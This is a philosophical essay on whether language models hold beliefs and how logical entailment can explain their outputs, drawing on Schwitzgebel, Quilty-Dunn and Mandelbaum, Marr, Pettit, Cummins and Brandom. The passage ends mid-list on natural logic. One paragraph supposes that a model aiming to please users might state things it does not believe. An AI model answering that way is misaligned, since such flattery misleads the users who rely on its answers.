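A language model may have no feelings and so be unable to match the full profile. Schwitzgebel has suggested a reduced kind of belief for models, which leaves out feelings. A model believes P in this sense if it consistently outputs P when asked, rarely denies P, and commonly outputs what follows from P and its other beliefs when relevant to the conversation. He thought that GPT-4 might believe in this sense that Paris is the capital of France, but not that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

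Schwitzgebel mainly objects that representationalism, the view that believing something requires an internal representation of it, assumes too much about how minds work. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses its proponents of treating a "cartoon sketch of the mind" as real. He has also said that he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the very structure a person has when they believe their daughter is at school. So he is closer to being agnostic about internal sentences than to denying them.

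### The case against dispositionalism

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that dispositional accounts of belief leave out what makes beliefs have the effects they do. Their criticism also applies to Dennett and Davidson, since neither treats belief as a matter of internal structure.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's first objection to dispositionalism concerns causation. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition to act needs an event to set it off, such as the activation of a mental representation. Dispositionalists could answer that the real cause is an underlying brain state, but no single kind of brain state seems to correspond to a given belief. If dispositionalists say instead that the cause is an underlying psychological state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this state will turn out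 to be a representation. The problem is pressing for inference, because in an inference some beliefs cause another.

Dispositionalists could reply that they never meant to describe the mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that citing a disposition can be informative, as when someone's conscientiousness helps us understand why they have no credit card debt. They also say that representationalists need not think of representations as language-like. So even if their argument about causes succeeds, it establishes only that there are internal states with content, and the toy system showed that such states need not have the form of a sentence.

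Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence from card sorting bears more directly on the form of beliefs. In an experiment from the 1950s, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although these are the same cards. They conclude that the two groups' beliefs about the task differed in structure, because one group's contained negations. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort more slowly, but this only restates the result.

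But the two groups also heard different sentences, and a sentence with two negations may be harder to work from, whatever form the resulting belief takes. This explanation would become less plausible if people were still slower long after they had understood the instruction. With a language model, the explanation would remain plausible for longer, because the instruction stays in the input and the model can use its wording at every step.

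Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a very dull task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell others that it had been fun. Some received $20 for this and others $1. Those who received $1 later said they had liked the task more. The explanation is that lying for almost nothing conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun. A list of dispositions can include this change but doesn't explain it. The explanation needs beliefs that interact because their contents conflict, but it doesn't obviously need those beliefs to have logical form.

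Another disagreement concerns which beliefs people store. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than 127, and doubts that there is a simple answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think response times could show whether such a belief is stored or inferred, because retrieving a stored belief usually takes less time than inferring a new one. Such timing tests are hard to apply to a language model, because it runs the same layers for every token however hard the question is.

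Schwitzgebel has a counterargument about causes. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. The cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer on the bottom shelf of the fridge door, or that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge. If representationalists are right, it seems there must be a fact about which of these representations made her get up, but it is hard to see what would determine that fact. Moore and Botterill (2023), however, argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the older dispositional accounts do not succeed.

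### Matthews and the analogy with temperature

Matthews (1994), *The measure of mind*, explores an analogy between attributing beliefs and measuring weight. When we say that Jones weighs 150 pounds, we use a number to describe Jones, but the number isn't inside Jones. On this account, when we say "Jones believes that interest rates will fall", the proposition that interest rates will fall picks out a psychological state in roughly the way that a number picks out a weight. The attribution is true if Jones is in that state. According to Robert Matthews's Rutgers profile, he combines this view with a dispositionalist account of the states themselves. Davidson also came to endorse a measurement view.

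For example, suppose one body is at 20 degrees Celsius and another is at 40. The number 20 is half of 40, but nothing in the first body need be half of anything in the second. In Fahrenheit the same bodies are at 68 and 104 degrees, and 68 is not half of 104, so the ratio comes from our choice of scale.

Other relations among the numbers do reflect physical facts about the bodies. On both scales, the third body is hotter than the second, and the gap between them is twice the gap between the first and second (20 degrees against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). To use a scale properly, we have to know which relations among its numbers correspond to something physical.

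Different sentences can express the same proposition. In the toy system, which holds one number for each possible case, "P or Q" and "It is not the case that not P and not Q" describe the same state, just as "20 degrees Celsius" and "68 degrees Fahrenheit" describe the same temperature. The word "or" comes from the sentence we chose to describe the state, just as the number 20 comes from choosing the Celsius scale.

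Entailment, however, corresponds to something in the system. Because P entails "P or Q", whenever the numbers for the cases where P is true add up to 1, so do the numbers for the cases where "P or Q" is true. The counterpart in a language model might be that states we describe with the premises about Jane and John reliably lead to a state we describe with "John is reading a book".

Weatherall (1996), in *What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology*, examines some philosophers' argument that we need not posit sentences in a language of thought if using propositions to describe minds is no more puzzling than using numbers to describe bodies. The analogy does remove one reason for positing them, since a sentence can describe a state accurately without resembling it. But it can't show that they are absent, because some measured things do have the structure of their measures. A pile of 40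 identical bricks contains two piles of 20, so "half" describes the bricks as well as the numbers. Whether a model's internal states have the structure of the sentences we use to describe them is an empirical question.

The analogy with measurement may also have consequences its supporters don't want. Green (1999) argues in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* that if attributing beliefs is like measuring, then belief and desire themselves, not just their relation to propositions, are products of the chosen system of representation.

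### Do language models qualify?

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) uses interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's and Davidson's. The paper defines it roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation must be simpler than its rivals without losing too much accuracy, and it must predict what the system would do in many other circumstances. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is about as simple as citing gravity, but it predicts less well. A full account of a person's cells might predict that the person will buy a coffee, but it would be far more complicated than saying the person wants one.

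They consider the rival view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, and only pass on meaning that people put into text. They defend this view at length for most of what models write, even when the sentences are new. The view has more difficulty explaining new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. The simplest explanation is that the model intends it to refer to him.

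They conclude only that such cases are evidence of beliefs and intentions for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. For instance, suppose you think interpretationism is 40% likely to be true. The new names might raise your probability that models have beliefs from 50% to 90% if interpretationism is true, and leave it at 20% if interpretationism is false. Your overall probability would rise from 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32% to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%.

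The Jane and John example is weaker evidence of belief than the new name. Lederman and Mahowald allow that a model without beliefs could pick up general features of its training text, such as intelligibility, and reproduce them in new sentences. Perhaps it could pick up the validity of common arguments in the same way. We can explain the model's answer by entailment without deciding whether it has beliefs, because a model can accept a sentence, in the sense of answering that it is true, whether or not it believes it.

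In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test models against both interpretationism and representationalism. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, since they take a system's beliefs to be whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. A single answer about John is therefore little evidence of either. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change course when a plan fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session begins without memory of the last, and training may have left a mix of competing tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the question open.

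They think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and can study what each one does. They already find strong evidence that models represent the world internally. But the representations that matter to them need only have truth conditions and play the right part in producing behaviour, so this evidence does not show whether any of them has logical form. They also think that a model can form momentary beliefs during a conversation, which Gottlieb and colleagues deny.

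### Answers that change with the wording or the role

All these attributions require the model's behavior to be somewhat stable. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether John is reading a book, and "yes" again when asked whether it is false that he is. A tendency to say "yes" would predict its answers better than any belief about John. In Matthews's terms, the model would be like a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other, which has no single temperature even though we could still measure each end.

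Perhaps we should assess a model's beliefs separately for each session. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might involve a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly think that people store their beliefs in separate fragments. Each fragment can be consistent even when a person's beliefs as a whole are not. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street and the nearby railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north to south and the other east to west.

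This helps with the Jane and John example, where the model needs to retain the premises for only one conversation. It helps much less with variation in wording. If every rewording of the question created a new agent, each agent would have given only one answer, and attributing beliefs to it would predict nothing beyond that answer.

While a model plays a role, we should judge its consistency by whether its answers fit with each other and with everything it has accepted in that role. Suppose a user tells the model to play a character who knows that John cannot read. If the model then denies that John is reading a book, its answer may look unstable, but it now has an additional premise that conflicts with the other two.

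Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain unstable answers. The model would then sometimes say things it doesn't believe. One could test this by telling the model that the user thinks John is not reading and checking whether its answer follows the user's opinion. If it does, an interpretationist has found a pattern of agreement with users that has little to do with entailment.

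Variation in wording is a problem for output-level explanations even if we set belief aside. A model may infer "John is reading" from one version of the premises but not from another with the same meaning. Both versions entail the conclusion, so the entailment can't explain why the model draws it from only one.

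## How a logical relation can explain an output

Even if a model infers "John is reading a book" from every wording of the premises, it isn't obvious how entailment could explain this. Entailment is an abstract relation, so it can't cause anything. Internally, the model performs only arithmetical operations, and each one depends on the numbers that came before it.

Abstract facts sometimes explain concrete ones. Three children can't share 23 biscuits equally without breaking any, because 3 does not divide 23. The arithmetic causes nothing, but it makes an equal division of whole biscuits impossible. Entailment doesn't constrain a model in this way, since a model can output "P or Q" and "not P" and still output "not Q". An explanation that cites entailment therefore has to connect the relation between the sentences with what the model does.

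One way to test such a connection is to ask what would have happened if things had been different. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recommend a test of this kind for claims about causes. On the view they adopt, X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. About the model's answer that John is reading, we might ask:

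- What if the second premise had been "Jane is watching a show"?
- What if the sentences had been about flugels?
- What if the model had learned from different text?
- What if someone had altered its activations halfway through?

### Marr's computational level

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that we need to understand a system such as vision at three levels. The lowest level concerns its physical parts, and the middle level concerns the algorithm it follows. The highest, the computational level, concerns "what the device does and why", a description quoted in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*.

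Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and it should add rather than multiply because addition fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, and the order in which the cashier rings up the goods doesn't affect the total. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that such a reason is a real part of the explanation because it shows that the function a system computes is appropriate to its task.

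In the Jane and John example, the model is asked whether one can infer a conclusion from some premises. If all goes well, it computes a function that gives "yes" when the premises entail the conclusion and "no" when they don't. This function is appropriate because John is reading in every situation where both premises are true. From this account we can predict what the model would answer if the second premise were different, or if the sentences were about flugels.

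Explaining an output by a logical relation doesn't tell us what would happen if someone altered the activations, since many algorithms compute the same function. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* treats this as a strength of theories at a similar level of abstraction, which pick out a whole class of algorithms and draw attention to what they have in common. The four-number toy system belongs to the same class as a program that matches inner sentences against a rule for "or". Marr wanted explanations at all three levels, and according to the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*, a theory restricted to one of them is incomplete.

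A computational-level account also has to be true of the model it describes. It would be false of the four models in Wang and Shi's experiment that assigned the right answer an average probability below 50%.

Even for a reliable model, entailment doesn't always determine what the output should be. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, makes a similar point about chess. Good players choose different moves in the same position, so no single function from positions to moves counts as playing intelligent chess. Likewise, the premises about Jane and John entail that John is reading a book, but also that he is reading a book or the moon is made of cheese. Entailment determines the answer if the user asks "Is John reading a book?", but if the user asks "What follows?", we also need to explain why the model gave a conclusion worth stating.

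### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account of how a property can explain an event without being its immediate cause. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A molecule hits the glass and breaks a bond, but if that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass soon afterwards because the water is so hot. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the cracking, meaning that it ensures some molecule will break the glass.

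A model's activations correspond to the molecules, and the property of having accepted premises that entail Q corresponds to the temperature. The property includes acceptance because we can change which premises the model accepts, but not whether "P or Q" and "not P" entail Q. Different wordings of the premises, or different earlier messages in the conversation, would produce different activations. If those activations would all lead the model to answer that John is reading, the property programs for that answer.

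In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit distinguishes programming for an effect from the stronger condition of making a difference to it. A property programs for an effect if the lower-level state that realizes it brings about the effect, and any other state that could realize it would have done so too. The property makes a difference to the effect if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect. Pettit thinks programming is enough to answer Jaegwon Kim's worry that physical causes leave higher-level properties with no causal role.

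Inference seems to require the stronger condition. The model described earlier always answers with whichever activity the second premise leaves out. Whenever it accepts premises of the form "P or Q" and "not P", it outputs Q, so accepting such premises programs for its answer. But it gives the same answer when the premises no longer entail Q, so the entailment makes no difference.

Changing the premise once isn't enough to show that entailment makes a difference, because the words change too. A model might be responding only to the word "not". We could check this with "It is false that Jane is not watching a show", which contains "not" but doesn't rule out P, and "It is false that Jane is watching a show", which rules out P without using "not".

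Pettit's definitions also show that "accepting premises that entail Q" is too broad a property for a program explanation of the Jane and John answer. Some premises entail a conclusion only through an enormous proof, and no model draws every such conclusion. The explanation would have to cite a narrower property, such as accepting premises that entail Q by one step of disjunctive syllogism, which refers to the logical form of the input sentences. So an output-level explanation may need to refer to logical form to specify which inferences a model makes, while leaving open whether the model's activations also have logical form.

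### What training selects

Most writers respect entailment most of the time, so most text conforms to it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting this text, and should therefore favour whatever processes make the model's outputs conform to entailment.

Suppose that 95% of the training passages with premises like ours go on to state the conclusion that follows, and 5% deny it. If the model gives the correct continuation a probability of p and the other 1 − p, its average loss, which training tries to reduce, is −0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.20 when p is 0.95 and 0.24 when p is 0.99. It is lowest at 0.95, so pretraining would push p towards that value and no higher. Later feedback that rewards only correct answers could push it higher.

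We can use this explanation to predict how the model would have answered if it had learned from different text. If writers had regularly inferred "not Q" from "P or Q" and P, the model would probably have learned that fallacy. Training can therefore explain a model's logical mistakes as well as its successes. The explanation also makes entailment part of the causal history of the answer, through the people who wrote the text.

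But Cummins says of evolution that it might explain why we see depth and not how we see it, and the same seems true of training. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, quote a comparison by David Chalmers, who points out that natural selection only maximizes fitness and yet produced animals that see and fly. Knowing what selection rewards doesn't tell us what process it will produce. (There is one difference in training's favour. Cummins thinks evolution explains at best why a capacity is widespread in a population, whereas training changes one network step by step and can explain why that network has the capacity.)

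Training can also reward the right outputs and produce the wrong process. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a vision model that correctly labelled pictures of horses. Researchers found that it relied on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. Similarly, if every "or" problem in a model's training were a valid disjunctive syllogism, training would reward the shortcut of naming the activity that the second premise doesn't mention as much as it rewarded sensitivity to entailment.

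### Giving the model's reasons

We often explain why someone believes something by showing that it was the right thing to believe. The philosopher John McDowell distinguishes this rationalising kind of explanation from one that presents an event as an instance of how things generally happen. In our example, the rationalising explanation is that the model concluded that John is reading because the premises support that conclusion. Dennett's intentional stance relies on explanations of this kind.

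A rationalising explanation can show what a model ought to output if the premises change, but not what it would output. The premises support the shortcut model's answer about John as well as they would support the same answer from anyone else, even though that support has nothing to do with why the model gave it. Davidson noticed the same problem in explanations of action, since a person can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different reason. His solution was to require that the reason cause the action. For a language model, we could require that the answer would change if what the premises support changed.

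A logical relation can explain an output even if the system that produced it has no reasons. For example, we say that a calculator shows 12 because 7 plus 5 is 12, and nobody takes this to mean that the calculator has reasons. The explanation works because its makers designed it to get sums right, and because it would have shown 13 if we had typed 7 plus 6. Training can similarly lead a language model to produce conclusions that follow from the premises it is given, though less reliably.

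According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor claimed that the language of thought offered the first remotely plausible mechanical theory of how rationality, which concerns how one ought to think, could have effects. Training and difference-making together suggest another way it could. People's respect for entailment shapes the training text, the text shapes the weights, and the finished model's answers vary with what its premises entail. This account does not require the model's internal states to have logical form, but it also leaves out how the finished model works, which Fodor's theory was meant to explain.

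### Cummins's objection

Cummins would say this omission is serious. He argues that laws of nature only describe what happens, against the once widely held view that we explain an event by deriving it from a law and some starting conditions. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths at which hydrogen emits light, but nobody thinks it explains why hydrogen emits at those wavelengths. People used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins also mentions Molière's joke about doctors who say opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

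Psychologists call many of their regularities "effects", and Cummins thinks the name is right, since an effect is something to explain. By this standard, "the model infers Q because its premises entail Q" may only restate the capacity we wanted to understand. Cummins would explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how exercising them in an organized way amounts to exercising the original one, just as workers on an assembly line make a car by each doing simple tasks.

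One possible reply is that a logical relation can help explain a single output even though it doesn't explain the capacity. Knowing that a model's answers track entailment doesn't help us understand why it can do disjunctive syllogism at all. But if we ask why it said that John is reading, we learn from the same fact that the answer depended on the two premises, and that the model wasn't just agreeing with the user or repeating a familiar sentence. Even the dormitive virtue is slightly informative in this way. If someone falls asleep because of opium's power to cause sleep, we can rule out a dull lecture as the cause.

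A more ambitious reply uses Cummins's own method, which doesn't require the simpler capacities to belong to separate parts of the system. A cook's ability to bake a cake breaks down into other abilities of the whole cook, and someone's ability to multiply 27 by 32 includes the ability to multiply 2 by 7, which may not belong to any particular part of the brain. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that analyses of this kind can be good explanations by the general norms for scientific models.

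We could therefore break down the model's capacity into separate abilities without looking inside it. To answer the question about John, the model might recognize that the second premise denies one of the alternatives, work out which alternative remains, and check whether it is the one in the question. We can test each ability by asking the model about that step. In explaining the answer this way, we claim more than that the model's answers respect entailment, and our claim could turn out to be false.

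Outputs can also help us choose between rival analyses. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the partial products method taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly, so it takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. Both give the same answers, but we can identify the second by its timing. A language model's pattern of errors can provide similar evidence. Angius and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Schuster, who told models what some boxes contained and then described objects going in and out. GPT-3.5, an early model, named a box's contents correctly more than 90% of the time after one operation, but only a little over 25% of the time after seven. We would expect such a decline if the model worked out the contents one operation at a time and sometimes made mistakes, though longer descriptions might also be harder for other reasons.

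Cummins answers this by imagining a third machine that calculates how long the repeated-addition machine would take and delays its own answers to match. More generally, he thinks an analysis must eventually reach capacities that we can explain by how the system is built. Until it does, we have no reason to believe the system works as the analysis describes. A model might answer correctly when asked which alternative the second premise denies, but not use that step to answer the question about John. So an output-level explanation can do more than restate a capacity, but on Cummins's view it can't be complete.

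### Are statistical regularities enough?

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) raises a different objection, that a model's apparently logical outputs come from statistical regularities and not from explicit logical mechanisms. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each possible input a probability distribution over what comes next. Training makes this function match the statistics of text but doesn't require it to follow any logical rule, so a model will follow one only approximately and without any guarantee.

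Højer proposes two ways to measure how closely a model comes to doing so. The first measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when the input changes in a way that preserves its logic, such as swapping the two halves of an "or" sentence. For example, if the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after the swap and that of "No" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A perfectly consistent model would score zero on all such changes.

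The other measure is how far a conclusion's probability falls short of 1 when a given rule allows that conclusion. For "Yes", the shortfall is 0.1 before the swap and 0.3 after it. The measure makes sense only if we ask about one conclusion at a time, a restriction that Højer doesn't state. From "P and Q" one can infer P and can also infer Q, but a model can't give both a probability of 0.9 as the next thing it writes.

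The objection is right that nothing in pretraining guarantees consistency, but an output-level explanation only requires the model's answers to depend on entailment across some range of cases. We can use Højer's measures to find out how wide that range is. The explanation fails where the distance or the shortfall is large.

Explaining an output by a statistical regularity is also compatible with explaining it by a logical relation. If a model answers correctly about Jane and John, about flugels and about thousands of other pairs, its answers show a statistical regularity. To describe that regularity, we have to mention what the premises entail, or at least their logical form, because the sentences may have little else in common.

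The weakest part of the objection is the denial that there are logical mechanisms inside the model. Any system that reads a limited amount of text and assigns probabilities to the next token is a Markov kernel. That includes a program that translates the premises into symbols, runs a theorem prover on them and gives the correct answer a probability of 1. Calling a network a Markov kernel therefore can't show that it lacks internal logical forms, and an agnostic about them has no reason to accept Højer's denial. Højer does add that transformers compute their probabilities quite differently from a simple Markov model, and plans experiments on small transformers trained on text with a controlled logical structure.

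Højer would prefer researchers to say that models perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalizing from data. A model could do this without ever drawing a conclusion from premises.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a position between merely describing a system's behaviour and claiming that its rules are written down inside it. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory states the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has 20 rules for the individual words and one rule for combining them. Both theories give each sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell from what a speaker says which one the speaker tacitly knows.

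Evans thought the causes of a speaker's understanding could show whether the speaker understands sentences through their parts. If one underlying state is responsible for understanding all ten sentences that contain a certain name, damage to that state will affect all ten. A speaker who learned the sentences one by one could lose any of them and keep the other nine. This also answers an objection from W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which of several equally accurate sets of rules really guides a speaker.

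We can apply the same idea to inference. Suppose a model draws the right conclusion from "P or Q" and "not P" for a thousand pairs of sentences. If a single mechanism is responsible for all thousand inferences, the model has tacit knowledge of disjunctive syllogism, whereas if it has a thousand separate associations, it only conforms to the rule. Attributing tacit knowledge to the model is a claim about how it works internally, so it goes beyond an output-level explanation and begins to meet Cummins's demand to know how the model does it. But it doesn't require any internal state to have the form "P or Q".

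Budding argues that language models can meet the three conditions that Davies set for tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- Causal systematicity: when several transitions from input to output share a pattern in their meaning, a common causal factor inside the system produces them all.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern share some property that brings this common factor into play.

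Davies used "syntactic" to mean only a physical property that determines what an input state will cause. A state could have such a property without having parts like those of a sentence. Even so, Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this condition when they spread each representation over many units. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ somewhat from those in "a cup of coffee", so the two may share no property that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding proposes a weaker condition, under which inputs with similar meanings need only have vectors that lie close together, provided this leads the network to process them in the same way.

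Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Next they edited weights in one of the middle layers so that the model put the tower in another city, such as Rome. The model usually gave the new location in response to paraphrases too, and its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had stored each sentence separately, changing one shouldn't have changed its paraphrases.

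Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The model was an early one, some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where the tracing had located the fact, so the tracing may not show where the common factor is.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the experiments concern knowledge of facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, rather than knowledge of how to use "or". Budding's weaker condition may not suit inference so well either. "Jane is watching a show" and "Jane is not watching a show" share a topic and almost all their words, so a network might easily give them similar vectors, but disjunctive syllogism depends on treating them as opposites. The similarity that matters is between "Jane is not watching a show" and an unrelated denial, such as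 "The flugel was not blimmed".

To show that a model tacitly knows disjunctive syllogism, researchers would have to find something inside it whose removal breaks the inferences about Jane and John, about flugels, and others like them, but leaves inferences from "P and Q" to P intact. (Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm by intervening on both, is a stricter test of the same kind.) The toy system could pass the removal test. If we disabled the step that works out which cases an "or" premise excludes, the system would fail at disjunctive syllogism but still infer P from "P and Q", even though its four numbers never had the form of a sentence.

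## A formal theory that starts from entailment and incompatibility

Logicians can start with which sentences follow from which and which ones conflict, and define the logical words in terms of those relations. Logic textbooks usually start with logical forms instead. The student translates "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" into "P or Q" and then applies a definition of validity to the result. If this were the only way to define entailment, output-level explanations would depend on logical forms from the start, though these would be the forms of sentences and not of internal states.

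### Inferentialism

Robert Brandom developed inferentialism, the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. For instance, someone who understands "the street is wet" knows that rain would be a reason to believe it and that it rules out the street being dry. Most theories of meaning start instead with the conditions under which a sentence is true, and count an inference as good if it preserves truth.

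Brandom's theory concerns what people ought to conclude, which may differ from what they do conclude. Horty (2026) explains in a review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* that Brandom thinks sentences get their meanings from a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which an opponent can challenge any claim with reasons against it. The book, which Ulf Hlobil and Brandom published in 2024, includes a formal theory of what counts as a reason for or against a claim. One can use the formal theory without accepting that inference is all there is to meaning.

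### A base of four sentences

Hlobil and Brandom start with a set of sentences and a list of the good implications among them. An implication has some sentences on the left and some on the right, and it is good if it would be incoherent to accept everything on the left while rejecting everything on the right. If a good implication has nothing on the right, accepting everything on the left is already incoherent, so those sentences are incompatible. Brandom credits this device to the logician Gerhard Gentzen in *Lecture 3* (2025). Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains Hlobil and Brandom's definitions with everyday examples.

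We can build a small example from Allen's case of the rain and the roof, using four sentences:

- R: It is raining.
- W: The street is wet.
- C: The street has a roof over it.
- D: The street is dry.

If ⇒ stands for "implies", we might judge the main cases as follows:

| Implication | Good? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R ⇒ W | Yes | Rain normally makes streets wet. |
| R, C ⇒ W | No | The roof may keep the rain off. |
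| W ⇒ R | No | Somebody may have hosed the street down. |
| W, D ⇒ (nothing) | Yes | A street can't be both wet and dry. |
| R, D ⇒ (nothing) | Yes | Rain normally rules out a dry street. |
| R, C, D ⇒ (nothing) | No | A street with a roof can stay dry in the rain. |
| (nothing) ⇒ W, D | No | One can reject both, since the street may be damp. |

Each sentence can be on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible implications. In 175 of them, at least one sentence is on both sides. Hlobil and Brandom's containment requirement makes all of these good, because nobody can coherently accept and reject the same sentence. The implication with nothing on either side counts as good by convention, which leaves 80.

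We have to settle those 80 using our judgements about rain and roofs, and by those judgements 17 are good. Nine have both W and D on the left. Six have R on the left and W on the right, without C on the left. The last two have R and D on the left, without W on either side or C on the left.

In most logics, adding a premise never takes a conclusion away, but here adding that there is a roof defeats the inference from rain to a wet street. Someone might object that the original inference was never good and only looked good because we assumed there was no roof. Topos Institute answers a similar objection about inferring that an animal has four legs because it is a cat. We would have to add that the cat has not lost a leg, that it didn't grow another after exposure to radiation, and so on. If the list never ends, hardly any everyday inference is good by that standard.

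So R ⇒ W is good without being an entailment. W and D, however, are incompatible, and no further premise makes it coherent to accept both. We could therefore identify the strict relations as those that no further premise defeats, but this test depends on which sentences are in the set. If we left out C, nothing in the other three sentences would defeat R ⇒ W, and it would look like an entailment.

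### Adding "not" and "if"

None of the four sentences contains a logical word. Hlobil and Brandom add such words by rules that settle each implication containing them by looking at implications without them. Some premises imply "not A" exactly when adding A to them would make them incoherent, and accepting "not A" has the same effect as rejecting A. Some premises imply "if A then B" exactly when those premises and A together imply B. For the street, this gives the following results:

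- D implies "not W", because W and D are incompatible.
- "Not W" doesn't imply D, because one can coherently reject both W and D.
- "If it is raining, the street is wet" follows from no premises at all, because R implies W.
- The same conditional doesn't follow from C, because R and C together don't imply W.

Each result restates something we had already decided about the original four sentences, as we would expect from Brandom's view of logical words. Once speakers have the word "if", they can also deny the connection between rain and wet streets, or use it as a premise. The rules add no new implications among the original sentences.

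We can derive the laws of logic in the same way. To test whether "P or Q" and "not P" imply Q, we replace accepting "not P" with rejecting P, then ask whether anyone can coherently accept "P or Q" while rejecting both P and Q. The rule for "or" requires checking three cases: accepting P, accepting Q, and accepting both. The third is needed because a conclusion that follows from P and from Q separately might not follow from the two together. In every case, someone would be accepting and rejecting the same sentence, which containment rules out. So it follows that John is reading a book, and the same argument would work for flugels.

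Every argument valid in classical logic also holds in this theory. If the only good implications are those that containment requires, the result is exactly classical logic.

The theory still uses logical form, because "P or Q" has parts and the rule for "or" depends on them. But we explain logical form last, in terms of relations among simpler sentences, whereas the textbook method starts with it. The theory also leaves open what happens inside anyone who draws these inferences.

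### Natural logic

Hlobil and Brandom treat their original sentences as having no parts, whereas MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, work out how ordinary sentences are related by comparing their parts. They wanted a program that could judge whether one English sentence follows from another. An earlier system translated English into formal logic, but everyday language is so hard to translate that the system found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in one set of tests. The most successful programs relied on how similar two sentences were, which made them unreliable with words like "not" and "every".

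MacCartney and Manning use seven relations, which can hold between words, phrases or whole sentences:

| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | They apply to the same things. |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | Everything in the first is in the second. |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | Everything in the second is in the first. |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | Everything is one or the other, and nothing is both. |
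| Alternation | cat, dog | Nothing is both, but some things are neither. |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | Everything is at least one, and some things are both. |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | None of the other relations holds. |

Negation and alternation are both kinds of incompatibility. "Wet" and "dry" are in alternation, because a street can be damp.

To compare two sentences, the program changes one into the other by small edits, finds the relation that each edit produces, and combines the results. One of MacCartney and Manning's examples is the inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", which we could divide into three edits:

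1. Replace "cat" with "dog". Nothing is both, so the two sentences are in alternation.
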